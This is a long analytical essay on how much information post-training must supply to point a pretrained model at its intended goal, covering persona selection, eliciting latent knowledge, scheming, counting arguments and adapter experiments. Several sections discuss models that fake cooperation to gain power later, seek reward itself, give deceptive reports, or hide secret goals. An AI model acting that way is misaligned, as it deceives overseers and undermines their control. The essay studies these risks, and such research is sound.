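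In his 2024 essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth gave a 10–20% chance that natural abstraction basically fails. An advanced system's concepts might then be so alien that a faithful translation of a human concept would be extremely long, and K(goal | model) would be large. In that case, he thinks a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable.

Yudkowsky replied under the essay that he wouldn't be surprised to find a concept of electrons inside an AI. He expects AI and human concepts to differ much more when they depend on the thinker's own workings, as "easy to understand" does, and he counts human values among these. Another commenter objected that people use their stated values to model themselves, so a clear representation of those values, even the ones people try and fail to express, helps predict what people say and do. The commenter compared this to predicting students'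 mistakes, which is easier if you know the right answer. This objection seems especially strong for language models, since pretraining consists of predicting what people write.

Yudkowsky guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether machine-learning training can robustly point a system in any direction its builders choose. Wentworth replied that they probably agreed on this, because he didn't expect training to do that either. He is more hopeful about "retargeting the search", in which researchers would find the right concept inside a model and edit the model so that its general problem-solving serves that concept. Since he has little confidence that ordinary feedback will select the right concept, his case depends most on the premise that pretraining forms simple concepts of what people value.

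One commenter on *The Plan 2025 Update* criticized retargeting because they expect values to be spread messily across a mind, which would make changing them precisely about as hard as writing a new mind. Another replied that people can readily plan for goals quite different from their own, and that these plans are not much worse than their real ones, which suggests that general planning ability can serve almost any goal.

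### Barnett on GPT-4 as a value function

In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 was evidence that one part of the problem, which he calls value identification, was easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had suggested. Value identification means producing a function that rates how good an outcome is, accurately enough to give to a machine. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares had illustrated the difficulty with *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room because his instructions leave out everything else he cares about.

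Barnett claims that GPT-4 distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones almost as reliably as an ordinary person, and that anyone can get its judgment by asking. The second part matters to him as much as the first, because nobody could use a system as a value function if it understood human values perfectly but lied about them or stayed silent.

This gives a rough upper bound on K(goal | model). A question of 300 characters takes at most 2,400 bits at eight bits per character, so that many bits, plus the code that runs the model, are enough to extract the verdicts. In 2020 Wentworth had only an analogy with trees to suggest that the description would be short. The bound doesn't count the feedback GPT-4 had already received in post-training, which helped make its answers dependable. It also applies only to verdicts of GPT-4's quality.

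Barnett accepts that getting a system to pursue the function is a separate problem, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that value identification is completely solved. He also doesn't claim that Yudkowsky's group ever expected advanced systems to be unable to understand people, though Yudkowsky and Soares dispute his account of what they did expect. His argument depends almost entirely on the premise that pretraining produces usable concepts, and he doesn't say how much feedback would be needed to make one of those concepts guide the system's behavior.

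His standard of success is also more debatable than he allows. He thinks it unreasonable to demand much better than ordinary human judgment. That seems right for a function that people consult. But a powerful system that searches millions of possible outcomes for the one with the highest score will tend to find outcomes that the function has misjudged, and a function as accurate as an average person may misjudge quite a few.

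### Dearnaley on getting close enough

Roger Dearnaley, who writes on the forum LessWrong, argues that feedback may only need to come close to the intended goal. His argument relies on value learning, a type of design in which a system treats human values as unknown and keeps gathering evidence about them. He argues that such a system will move towards the right values on its own if it starts near enough to them. Dearnaley calls the set of starting points from which this works a basin of attraction, like a valley where a ball rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes.

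His new claim is that any sufficiently capable system with roughly the right goals would take up value learning on its own. It would reason as follows. It is finite and fallible, so its way of choosing actions may contain mistakes. People built it for their own purposes, so any difference between its goals and what they wanted is a defect in the design. It can't use its present goals to decide whether to replace them, because the answer is predictable and so carries no information. It should therefore weigh the evidence about what its makers want, as a scientist would, and ask them when in doubt.

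If this is right, feedback has to select a region of goals instead of a single goal. If the basin contains 1% of the prior, log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits are enough to select it, even if the exact goal at the bottom has a prior probability of one in a billion. Dearnaley doesn't estimate the size of the basin. He lists the knowledge a system would need to follow each step, such as evolutionary theory, basic engineering and approximate Bayesian reasoning. A language model can learn much of this from text.

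A commenter objected that the argument uses "purpose" in two senses: the reason a thing exists and the aim it has adopted. A system could recognise that its makers had given it a faulty goal and still pursue it. Dearnaley partly concedes this when he describes the basin's edge. He thinks a system as self-interested as an evolved animal could accept every step of the reasoning and remain unmoved, and that training on human writing makes this much self-interest the likely default. If so, pretraining may leave a model outside the basin, and feedback has to overcome a trait that appears throughout the training text.

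The basin may also have more than one bottom. Dearnaley imagines two similar goals that would each count as full alignment. A system that is far from both can improve towards both at once, but as it gets closer, somebody has to choose between them. Unlike the basic selection argument, his argument therefore needs the premise that a system with nearly the right goal will try to correct it.

In the discussion, Dearnaley says the hard part is getting a language model to consistently simulate a character who sees serving people as its purpose. He says such characters are rare in human writing because evolved humans seldom behave that way.

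### Feedback as evidence about a character

A base model learns from its training text to simulate many personas, which are characters or types of speaker. One account of post-training is that it mainly selects and refines one of these personas.

In 2021 Xie and colleagues gave an early, related account of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. They explained it as a kind of Bayesian inference, in which the model infers which of the hidden concepts behind its pretraining documents would have produced the examples.

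Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply similar reasoning to training that does change the weights. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and they credit the underlying idea to earlier writers. When someone uses a chatbot, the network writes the lines of a character whom they call the Assistant. Pretraining leaves it with a range of hypotheses about who this character might be, and every training example, with its prompt x and its reply y, is evidence about which hypothesis is right:

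P(persona | examples) ∝ P(persona) · P(y₁ | x₁, persona) · P(y₂ | x₂, persona) · …

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose one persona is four times as likely as the others to give each reply. Each example then provides 2 bits of evidence for that persona, and ten examples multiply its odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million. If its odds started at one in a million, they are now roughly even. As with labels, examples can't distinguish between personas that would have given those replies with the same probabilities.

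The formula also implies that the same behaviour can teach different things, depending on what it suggests about the speaker. A developer who wants a model to keep its instructions confidential could train it to say that it has none or that it can't share them. Both replies keep the secret, but Marks and colleagues expect the false one to favour a persona willing to lie in general.

### Evidence for the persona account

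Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training included no examples of it doing so. This fits the idea that the model uses facts about a character to decide how to play it. It also shows that a description can sometimes replace demonstrations, which is useful when the intended behaviour is easy to describe but tedious to demonstrate.

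Other evidence comes from inside the networks. Chen and colleagues found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Amplifying these directions changes the model's behaviour. Prompts and training both change a trait by shifting activity along the same direction, which suggests that training works at least partly like supplying context. Marks and colleagues also cite a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. In the base model, the same direction seems to represent helpful, professional people. They caution that researchers may find the reused parts of a network easier to interpret than the new ones, in which case this evidence would make reuse look more extensive than it is.

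The prior contains bad characters as well. When researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning as a remark about hiding a secret goal, the model continued by writing that the goal was making paperclips. It is hard to see how post-training would have rewarded this answer, which is a stock example from discussions of AI catastrophe, so the model seems to have drawn on what people have written about AI. Developers can change this part of the prior. Tice and colleagues found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text made the resulting assistant behave better, while adding descriptions of malign ones made it behave worse. Descriptions of well-behaved systems raise p before any feedback arrives, so the feedback has to supply fewer bits.

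### How far the persona account goes

The account depends most on the premise that training reuses what the pretrained model already contains. Marks and colleagues defend this premise partly by analogy with evolution, which adapted one set of forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. A network that can already simulate people pursuing goals can reuse that ability to produce goal-directed behaviour, and a helpful, knowledgeable person could do nearly everything that developers ask of an assistant.

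Proponents of this view accept that post-training can teach skills that no persona had, such as the syntax for calling a particular software tool. It also doesn't have to produce one consistent character. *The Persona Selection Model* describes the outcome as a distribution over Assistants, which the conversation narrows further. A prompt full of examples in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests can override post-training, because it is strong evidence about the character in that conversation.

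The paper rejects the strictest version of the view, in which a post-trained model is still only a predictor with revised beliefs about the speaker. In one test, a user's message offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it liked if a coin came up heads and a harmful task if it came up tails, and the model had to continue the user's message. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. A pure predictor would have no reason to let the Assistant's preferences affect a coin toss that somebody else reports. The Assistant's traits may be affecting text written in other voices, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own, and the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

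Reuse could also decline as post-training grows. Networks that started from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, so training can create goal-directed behaviour without a persona to build on. Marks and colleagues expect more post-training to give it more opportunity to do so, though in their experience the large increase during 2025 didn't make the persona account a worse guide. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes seriously the fear that training will produce a tangle of inhuman drives that happen to earn high reward, but finds it less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for systems of intermediate ability.

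Even a model made entirely of familiar personas could acquire a goal that none of them has. Marks and colleagues imagine a base model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies. It could also learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Neither character would then be lying, but the system as a whole would still be deceiving its users.

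## The view that feedback leaves several concepts in play

An Alice who lies about the 2024 Olympics and an Alice who turns into Bob whenever those Games come up would give the same answers throughout that developer's training set. More questions of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them, because their answers would match on those too. Concepts can be close in the same way, predicting almost all the same feedback but differing elsewhere. People who worry about close concepts often grant that a pretrained model has the intended one and that a few bits would be enough to name it. They object that no amount of feedback can decide between two concepts that predict it equally well.

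### Working out the odds

Call the intended concept A and its rival B. If training weighed evidence as Bayes' rule prescribes, then

log₂ [ P(A | labels) / P(B | labels) ] = log₂ [ P(A) / P(B) ] + Σ log₂ [ P(labelᵢ | A) / P(labelᵢ | B) ]

Measured in bits, the odds of concept A over concept B after training equal the prior odds plus a contribution from each label, which is positive if the label is more probable under A than under B. A label that both concepts predict equally well contributes log₂ 1 = 0, so even a million such labels leave the odds where the prior put them.

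Let A be "good for the user" and B "approved by the rater", which here means what a typical rater would prefer after a quick read. Suppose they disagree on 1 comparison in 1,000, for instance when the more confident answer contains an error that only a specialist would notice. Suppose also that specialists do the labelling, so the labels follow what is good for the user, except that 10% of them are wrong at random. When the concepts disagree, a correct label is nine times as probable under A as under B and contributes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. A wrong label takes away the same amount. The average is

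0.9 × 3.17 − 0.1 × 3.17 ≈ 2.5 bits

per disagreement, or about 0.0025 bits per comparison. If A starts 10 bits behind, at odds of 1 to 1,024, it takes about 3,900 comparisons on average to draw level.

| How often the concepts disagree | Average bits per comparison | Comparisons needed to make up 10 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.025 | 390 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0025 | 3,900 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.000025 | 390,000 |
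| Never | 0 | No number is enough |

Those 3,900 comparisons would include only about four disagreements on average, so luck matters a good deal, and there is a 2% chance that they would include none. Drawing level is also a low standard, and odds of 99 to 1 in favour of A would take about 6,500 comparisons. But a dataset the size of Olmo 3's, with 200,000 comparisons, would include about 200 disagreements and put A about 500 bits ahead. On these assumptions, existing amounts of feedback are more than enough, and random mistakes hardly matter.

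The result changes if the labels come from ordinary raters who miss the same errors that B misses. Let m be the share of disagreements in which the raters are misled. Each disagreement then contributes (0.8 − 1.6m) × 3.17 bits on average. At m = 0.4, making up 10 bits takes about 20,000 comparisons. At m = 0.5, feedback contributes nothing on average, and above that it favours B. If the raters are always misled, 3,900 comparisons turn a 10-bit disadvantage into a 20-bit one. This is also why Wentworth wanted feedback that was good, but not good enough to reveal how the developers had collected it.

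### Predicting values and having them

Yudkowsky's 2023 reply to Barnett concerns the same gap between having a concept and acting on it, though it does not use odds. He wrote that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting which answers people would approve of. He thinks the theory of making a system's beliefs accurate is straightforward, unlike the theory of shaping its preferences. He grants that better predictions help, but compares this to the way smoother ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine.

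Yudkowsky thinks the complexity of values makes the second task harder and more dangerous than it would be if the target were a single bit. An example with invented numbers shows how he could be right. Suppose a goal consists of 100 separate yes/no choices, each of which matters to one comparison in 1,000. Then 100 other goals differ from it in exactly one choice. After 4,600 comparisons, an average of one choice will still not have come up, so how it is settled will depend on the prior. If the goal were a single, equally rare choice, the chance that it had not come up would be only 1%. Some of the choices that make up human values probably matter much less often than once in 1,000 comparisons.

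One participant in the discussion summarized Barnett's side as saying that a very short program can now point to roughly human values by calling GPT-4 and asking it what is good. Another replied that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever picks up would be just as short and solve nothing. A third thought the analogy was poor because a stranger lacks context and is too slow to consult about every decision, while a system built around a language model could use the model's understanding throughout. I find this reply persuasive for systems that engineers assemble by hand.

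Post-training works differently, because nobody builds the evaluation into the model. Training adjusts the weights until the model's answers score well, and any concept that produces those answers would score equally well.

Another participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and had none of its own. Knowing that its training began with prediction doesn't answer the question. In the loose sense of "goal" used so far, we find out by looking at what the model does in cases where the candidate concepts imply different behavior.

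Soares thinks developers can probably avoid describing human values in detail by using indirection, which means telling a system to pursue whatever careful people would endorse. In his view, they would still have to get the indirection right and, a larger problem, point an AI at anything at all. As an example of indirection gone wrong, he describes a superintelligence that pursues what a language model's picture of a human would endorse, instead of what actual careful humans would. Small flaws in how the model imagines people doing philosophy could lead to large differences in the outcome. These two concepts are also close, because if the model imagines people accurately on everyday questions, everyday feedback will fit both.

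### Rivals that pretraining also supplies

Selecting an existing concept is easiest when the intended concept is the only suitable one the model has. Leon Lang, reviewing Wentworth's essay, doubted that it would be. He thought that human values are less of a single thing than trees are, and that the proxy may often be the more natural concept. His main hope was that proxies would be too specific to one training set-up for a model to have learned them in pretraining. He saw reason to doubt this too, because people write a lot about how they train AI systems and what goes wrong, and a model has to represent those proxies to predict such text.

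*Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, gives a detailed example. Developers train one model, the predictor, to forecast what a set of cameras will show after a series of actions. Some actions tamper with the cameras so that the picture looks fine whatever is happening. The predictor may well represent the tampering, because it affects the picture. The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions about what is happening.

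The reporter could learn to translate what the predictor represents into plain answers, or it could learn to work out what a person watching the footage would believe and give that as its answer. The developers can label only the cases they understand, and in those cases the two methods give the same answers. They give different answers when the cameras mislead people. If the developers unknowingly label such a case, their label will match what they believe, which favours the reporter that simulates them.

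ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. If the two are very different, the honest translation could be long and slow to compute. *ELK prize results*, ARC's assessment of proposed solutions, considers cases where simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating honestly. In those cases, a simulating reporter could use the predictor's internal state only as a source of random numbers and still be simpler than an honest one. Checking that the reporter uses the internal state would therefore not rule out a simulating reporter.

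ARC looks for methods that work in the worst case, so it is enough that the wrong reporter might be simpler. It is unclear whether the wrong reporter is usually simpler. A language model forms many of its concepts by predicting human text, which should make them easier to translate into human words. But the model also learns a great deal from that text about what people believe, including their mistakes, which makes the simulator easier to build too.

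In a comment on a review of *Discovering Latent Knowledge*, a paper on finding truth-like features inside models, one reader argued that the fact that a policy would score best does not mean that training will produce it. Rewards strengthen whatever computations produced the rewarded answer, so a model that answered honestly will have had its honest computations strengthened, and a few badly graded cases need not undo that. This is a fair objection to treating the highest-scoring policy as inevitable, but it leaves open which computations produced the early answers.

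### A model that wants the reward itself

Some rival concepts don't depend on any fixed picture of the raters. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, who also worked on the ARC report, argued that a capable model trained on human feedback could learn to do whatever gets the highest reward, because raters sometimes reward answers that developers don't want. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses such models in *Scheming AIs* (2023). If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, it might come to value the coins, something that nearly always accompanies them, or the reward. It might also want something unrelated and collect coins only because doing badly would lead the developers to change it. Carlsmith calls this last type of model a schemer if it cooperates in order to gain power later.

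The odds rule shows why these alternatives are hard to rule out. Labels from specialists could rule out "what a typical rater would prefer", because specialists sometimes disagree with the typical rater. But a model that aims to match the label, whatever it is, will try to predict the specialists' labels too. It does as well as a model with the intended goal when the specialists label correctly, and better when they make a predictable mistake. Feedback counts against it only when it mispredicts a label, so its odds against the intended goal depend mostly on the prior.

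The tie may not be exact, though. Carlsmith imagines two people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and needs the money for animal charities, while Fred enjoys doing the work efficiently. Even if they are equally able, Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion would hinder him. A model's abilities and goals might be mixed in the same way, so that a model with ulterior reasons for doing a task would do it slightly worse. An average difference of 0.001 bits per comparison would be almost impossible to notice, but over 200,000 comparisons it would add up to 200 bits.

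There are also reasons to think the prior favours the intended concept. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith points out that language models learn what "helpful" and "honest" mean before most of the training that shapes their goals. Early humans, by contrast, had no concept of genetic fitness for natural selection to build on. He thinks that learning these concepts early makes them more likely to shape a model's motives. A model may have learned what "reward" means just as early, so the argument is stronger against alien goals than against reward-seeking.

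### How many bits separate the candidates

In the discussion of Barnett's argument, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, restated Yudkowsky's point in terms of description length. As models improve, every goal becomes easier to describe in terms of what they already represent, including the unwanted ones. What matters is how the intended goal compares with its rivals:

K(intended goal | model) − K(rival goal | model).

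If training favours goals in proportion to 2 to the power of minus their description length, the intended goal's disadvantage in bits is its description length minus its rival's. Shortening the intended goal's description from 1,000 bits to 30 does not reduce this disadvantage if the rival's description shrinks from 990 bits to 20, because the gap is still 10 bits.

*Scheming AIs* tries to estimate the size of the difference. Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most about a million weights on average. But a schemer needs to understand honesty too, if only to fake it, so having a different goal doesn't save those weights. The relevant quantity is the number of extra weights needed to make the concept a goal, which may hardly depend on how complicated the concept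 is. "Pleasure" may be simpler than "wabi-sabi", the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, but it isn't obvious that a mind that understands both needs more machinery to pursue one than the other.

Carlsmith also considers a model that stores its concepts in a numbered list. Pointing to entry 15 takes about 4 bits, and pointing to entry 125,355 takes about 17, or 13 more. Even with 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, pointing to one takes no more than 50 bits on average. At one weight per bit, those 50 bits would use one twenty-billionth of the weights in a trillion-weight model. He concludes that any advantage in simplicity is probably very small.

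Fifty bits is a small share of the model's capacity, but a 50-bit disadvantage means odds of about a million billion to one against the intended goal. Whether this matters depends on how often the feedback separates the goals. At the 0.0025 bits per comparison of the earlier example, about 20,000 comparisons would make up the 50 bits. If the goals never disagree in training, the labels can't make up any of the difference. Carlsmith's estimate is therefore much more reassuring about rival goals that sometimes disagree with the intended one in training than about those that never do.

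He also doubts that simplicity alone decides which goal a model gets. If it did, and "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest goal, a model trained to collect gold coins should learn to maximise hydrogen. It seems far more likely to learn a goal that matters during training. This makes both the intended goal and the pursuit of reward more likely, because both matter throughout training.

### Counting goals

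Some pessimists argue that a model that scores well in training probably has a goal its developers don't want, because very many goals could lead a model to play along and only a few of them are intended. In the odds rule, the intended concept has to beat all its rivals together. If it has 1,000 rivals, each as likely as itself, it starts about 10 bits behind them combined.

Carlsmith takes this argument seriously but doesn't accept its strict form. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that is weak evidence of where Bob will eat, since he may prefer Mexican food. Training might likewise favour one whole class of goals. He notes that even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, 100 training steps that each halved the possibilities would make up the difference, and large runs have far more steps. But a step can halve the possibilities only if the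 goals produce some difference during training. For schemers that answer perfectly, this would have to be something like the extra reasoning they need. He settles on a "hazy" version, in which the variety of scheming goals is a reason to take scheming seriously but doesn't determine its probability.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They apply the same reasoning to a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. The number of ways to get those examples right and do anything on the other sums has more than 400 million digits, and practically all of those ways are useless for addition. Counting would therefore predict that the network learns nothing general, but the network does learn to add. Networks learn good solutions even though they can represent bad ones. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately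 trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones, and found them close to the good networks in the space of possible weights.

The number of possibilities also depends on how one describes them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer is 1/3 if one chooses two random points on the circle, 1/2 if one chooses a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if one chooses a random midpoint inside the circle. A "random" chord has no definite meaning until somebody specifies how to draw it, and the same holds for a random goal. In the discussion, a critic replied that almost any reasonable way of spreading probability over minds leaves friendly ones rare, unless one builds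 in very specific information. The essay's author granted that counts provide some evidence, but compared the argument to predicting that animals as clever as mice won't have legs, because most genomes that could produce such intelligence wouldn't produce legs.

Defenders of counting answer the addition example by weighting each possibility by its simplicity. More settings of the weights produce simple functions than complicated ones, so a weighted count correctly predicts that networks learn to add. That seems right, but the prediction then depends mostly on the simplicity prior and very little on the raw number of goals. The addition example is also only weak evidence about which of several close concepts a network will adopt. A network that hasn't learned to add fails on ordinary new sums, so a fresh test can catch it, but close concepts by definition all pass ordinary tests.

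Belrose and Pope also question whether there is always a fact about which goal a system has. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, because in the frog's world the two nearly always coincide. Belrose and Pope think this shows that looking for an exact inner goal is a mistake. Evolution only had to produce a frog that catches enough food in the situations it is likely to meet, and training likewise only has to produce good behaviour in the situations a model is likely to meet. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

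Their point about frogs removes the problem when the concepts always apply to the same things in practice, but not when someone starts dropping lead pellets into the frog's pond. Developers put models into new situations all the time, and what a model will do there is a practical question, whether or not we call the answer a goal.

### Whether training follows the odds rule

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly making small changes to its weights that improve the score. It is not guaranteed to give the same result as Bayes' rule. *Scheming AIs* discusses work by Chris Mingard and collaborators, who found that in some settings gradient descent behaves roughly as if it drew random networks until one matched the training results, which is close to what Bayes' rule would do. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence and guesses that the path training takes matters. Post-training also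 starts from a pretrained network instead of a random one, so results about random starting points may not carry over.

For one common method, part of the correspondence is exact. If developers maximise reward minus β times the KL divergence from the old model, with the divergence measured in natural logarithms, the best attainable distribution over answers is

new(y) ∝ old(y) · exp( reward(y) / β ).

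Belrose and Pope describe this as Bayesian inference, with the old model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. But the formula covers only answers to the training prompts, so two concepts that produce the same answers to those prompts satisfy it equally well. It does not determine how the model will respond to other prompts.

Even exact Bayesian inference over a network's weights is more complicated than a choice between two named concepts. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use a result from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many settings of the weights do the same thing. Suppose A predicts each label better than B by g bits on average, but is more complex by d, a measure of how much more precisely the weights have to be set. Leaving out smaller terms, the log odds in favour of A after n labels are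 about

n · g − d · log₂ n.

The penalty for complexity grows with the number of labels, but more slowly than the evidence does. With g = 0.0025, as in the worked example, A overtakes B after about 4,800 comparisons if d is 1 and about 63,000 if d is 10. A simple approximation of what the developers wanted can therefore stay ahead for thousands of comparisons, even when the labels are right and the intended behaviour fits them best. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments by Carroll and colleagues in which small networks first approached a simple solution and then moved to a more complex one that fitted the training data better, as the formula would suggest.

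Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues assume that the aligned solution is the more complex one, since human values involve many rules and exceptions. The formula doesn't require this assumption. If pretraining has already built the intended concept, and modelling the raters' quirks takes extra precision, then the intended concept is the simpler solution and has the advantage early on.

The differences between gradient descent and Bayes' rule weaken the arguments of both pessimists and optimists. The sum in the odds rule doesn't depend on the order of the labels, but the outcome of gradient descent can. If a model starts out using a human concept and scores well, training does little to move it to a simpler goal, however many such goals exist. This undermines predictions based on counting or simplicity. But training also does little to change a model that has come to rely on the raters' approval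 and already scores well. Such a model may learn four comparisons in which approval was the wrong guide as exceptions, whereas the odds rule would count them as strong evidence for the intended concept.

### How exact the goal has to be

Carlsmith accepts that current training will probably give models somewhat alien motives, and he grants Yudkowsky's fragility premise for long-term goals. But he denies that developers need to build systems that people could trust with unlimited power. He would rather they aim for a system that follows instructions safely, meaning that it doesn't resist shutdown or try to take control. This depends mostly on how the system judges its own actions, not on which distant outcomes it wants. For example, a person with a strict rule against lying will refuse to lie now, even if that leads them to tell five lies later. A model that rejects power-seeking in this way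 could be safe even if its reasons were quite strange.

He draws a comparison with image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make but are reliable enough for many uses. He is counting more concepts as acceptable, which reduces the number of bits needed. If one close concept in a thousand is exactly right, selecting it takes about 10 bits, but if a quarter of them lead to safe conduct, selecting one of those takes only 2. The feedback still has to separate safe concepts from unsafe ones. Ordinary training offers few real chances to seize power, so the labels may contain little evidence about what a model would do if it had one.

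Carlsmith concedes that strange motives make a model's behaviour in new situations harder to predict. He also takes seriously the worry that a system pursuing a long-term goal will look for ways around its prohibitions, such as a route to power that doesn't involve lying. He worries less about systems of intermediate ability, because they have fewer such routes and people can still restrict them from outside. Relying on alien motives to restrain systems smarter than people seems extremely dangerous to him, though he thinks it might work.

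## How little information it takes to adapt a pretrained model

Most of the bit counts so far rest on invented priors, such as one in a million. For ordinary tasks like school maths and translation, researchers have measured how much information it takes to make a pretrained model perform well, and the amounts are small, sometimes a few hundred bytes. These experiments test one premise of the selection argument, that a pretrained model already contains most of what post-training appears to teach it, although doing a task well is different from having a goal.

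### Short programs for hard tasks

LIMA, a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, popularized the idea that post-training adds little. They turned a pretrained model into a strong instruction-follower with 1,000 examples. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. Nobody could test this properly because they did not specify what counts as knowledge and what counts as format.

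Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace these vague terms with the measure introduced earlier, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score. If a task T consists of a supply of inputs, such as maths problems, and a rule that scores each answer, its complexity at a target average score δ is

C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

If the program can also read and run a model with weights θ, the same definition gives C(T, δ | θ). This is close to K(goal | model), with a score on a task in place of a goal. The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task:

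I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

A program that solved school maths problems without a pretrained model would have to interpret English and plan its steps, so C(T, δ), the length of the shortest such program, is presumably large. Nobody knows how to find that program, so the paper estimates only C(T, δ | θ), the length when the model is given. Its version of the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks need a long program from scratch but only a short one given a pretrained model.

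The researchers build these programs in three ways:

- The program contains a prompt, made up of a few worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task, and puts it in front of every question.
- The program contains training examples and finetunes the model on them before it answers anything.
- The program contains the finished weights of an adapter.

A pretrained model can compress prompts and training examples, so a text to which the model gives probability p takes only about log₂(1/p) bits to store. Examples that resemble what the model would have written itself take very few bits.

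The table shows some of their results for pretrained models. GSM8K is the set of school maths problems described earlier. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation, from 0 to 100. IFEval tests whether a model's text obeys simple rules, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding commas.

| Model and task | Program length in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B, GSM8K | 4,358 | 72.2% |
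| Olmo3-32B, GSM8K | 1.2 million | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B, GSM8K | 5 million | 67.6% |
| Olmo3-7B, English to French | 3,992 | 34.4 BLEU |
| Olmo3-7B, IFEval | 25 million | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3 (3 billion weights), GSM8K | 50 billion | 58.4% |

Without adaptation, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, and Olmo3-7B scored 22.6 BLEU in translation. The program that raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2% would fit in 545 bytes, or 4,360 bits. Most of that is ordinary Python code. The scripts for prompting or retraining a model take up 2,832 to 3,704 bits, which leaves roughly 650 to 1,500 bits for the prompt or the examples.

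Some of the jump is probably trivial. A base model with an empty prompt may follow a maths problem with another maths problem, and a couple of worked examples are enough to show that it should give an answer, and in what form. The rise to 72.2% therefore shouldn't be read as the effect of 650 bits of mathematical information.

### What the program lengths leave out

All these lengths are upper bounds, and some are very loose. The 50 billion bits for SmolLM3 are about enough to write out all 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, but the compressed training set took only about 30 million bits. A program that stored those examples and repeated the training with the same random numbers should in principle produce the same weights, and it would be over a thousand times shorter. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried to shorten their programs by combining stored examples with a few trained numbers.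 This didn't work, and they don't know whether that is because their programs are already close to the shortest possible.

In other ways the lengths understate the information needed. They exclude software libraries, which is reasonable because the same libraries serve every task, but they also exclude the search for the program. To find good adapters, the researchers trained on 395,000 examples for GSM8K and 37,000 for IFEval. They got the IFEval examples by having a post-trained Olmo3-32B write answers and keeping only those that obeyed the rules.

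For models that had already been through post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved the scores, whereas the pretrained Olmo3-7B needed 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. Post-training had already put the information that the program would otherwise supply into the weights. For the Olmo 3 family, this took about 45 billion tokens of data, or 180 gigabytes. According to the paper, that data included training material for both GSM8K and IFEval, so the models had in effect been trained for these tests.

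### How small an adapter can be

A LoRA adapter's rank is the width of its two thin matrices, so a rank-1 adapter multiplies a single column by a single row. Thinking Machines trained adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 and compared them with full finetuning, which updates every weight. On demonstrations, low-rank adapters matched full finetuning at first and then fell behind. Smaller adapters fell behind sooner, as expected if they were running out of capacity. Demonstrations hold about 1 bit per token, and networks can store about 2 bits per weight, so an adapter with 3 million weights would fill up after roughly 6 million tokens if it had to memorise everything.

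With reinforcement learning, the smallest adapter, of rank 1, matched the accuracy of full training on two sets of maths problems, within the noise in the results. The base model was Llama-3.1-8B. This fits the earlier count of at most 320,000 bits of reward, since the adapter could store almost twenty times as much. The researchers chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining data improves its maths, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds.

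They also trained a Qwen3 base model on a larger and harder set of problems. Training with adapters of different sizes progressed almost exactly as full training did, and the models developed the same backtracking and self-checking behaviors. The adapter's placement mattered more than a modest difference in size. Adapters confined to the attention layers, which move information between tokens, did worse than slightly smaller adapters in the layers that hold most of the weights.

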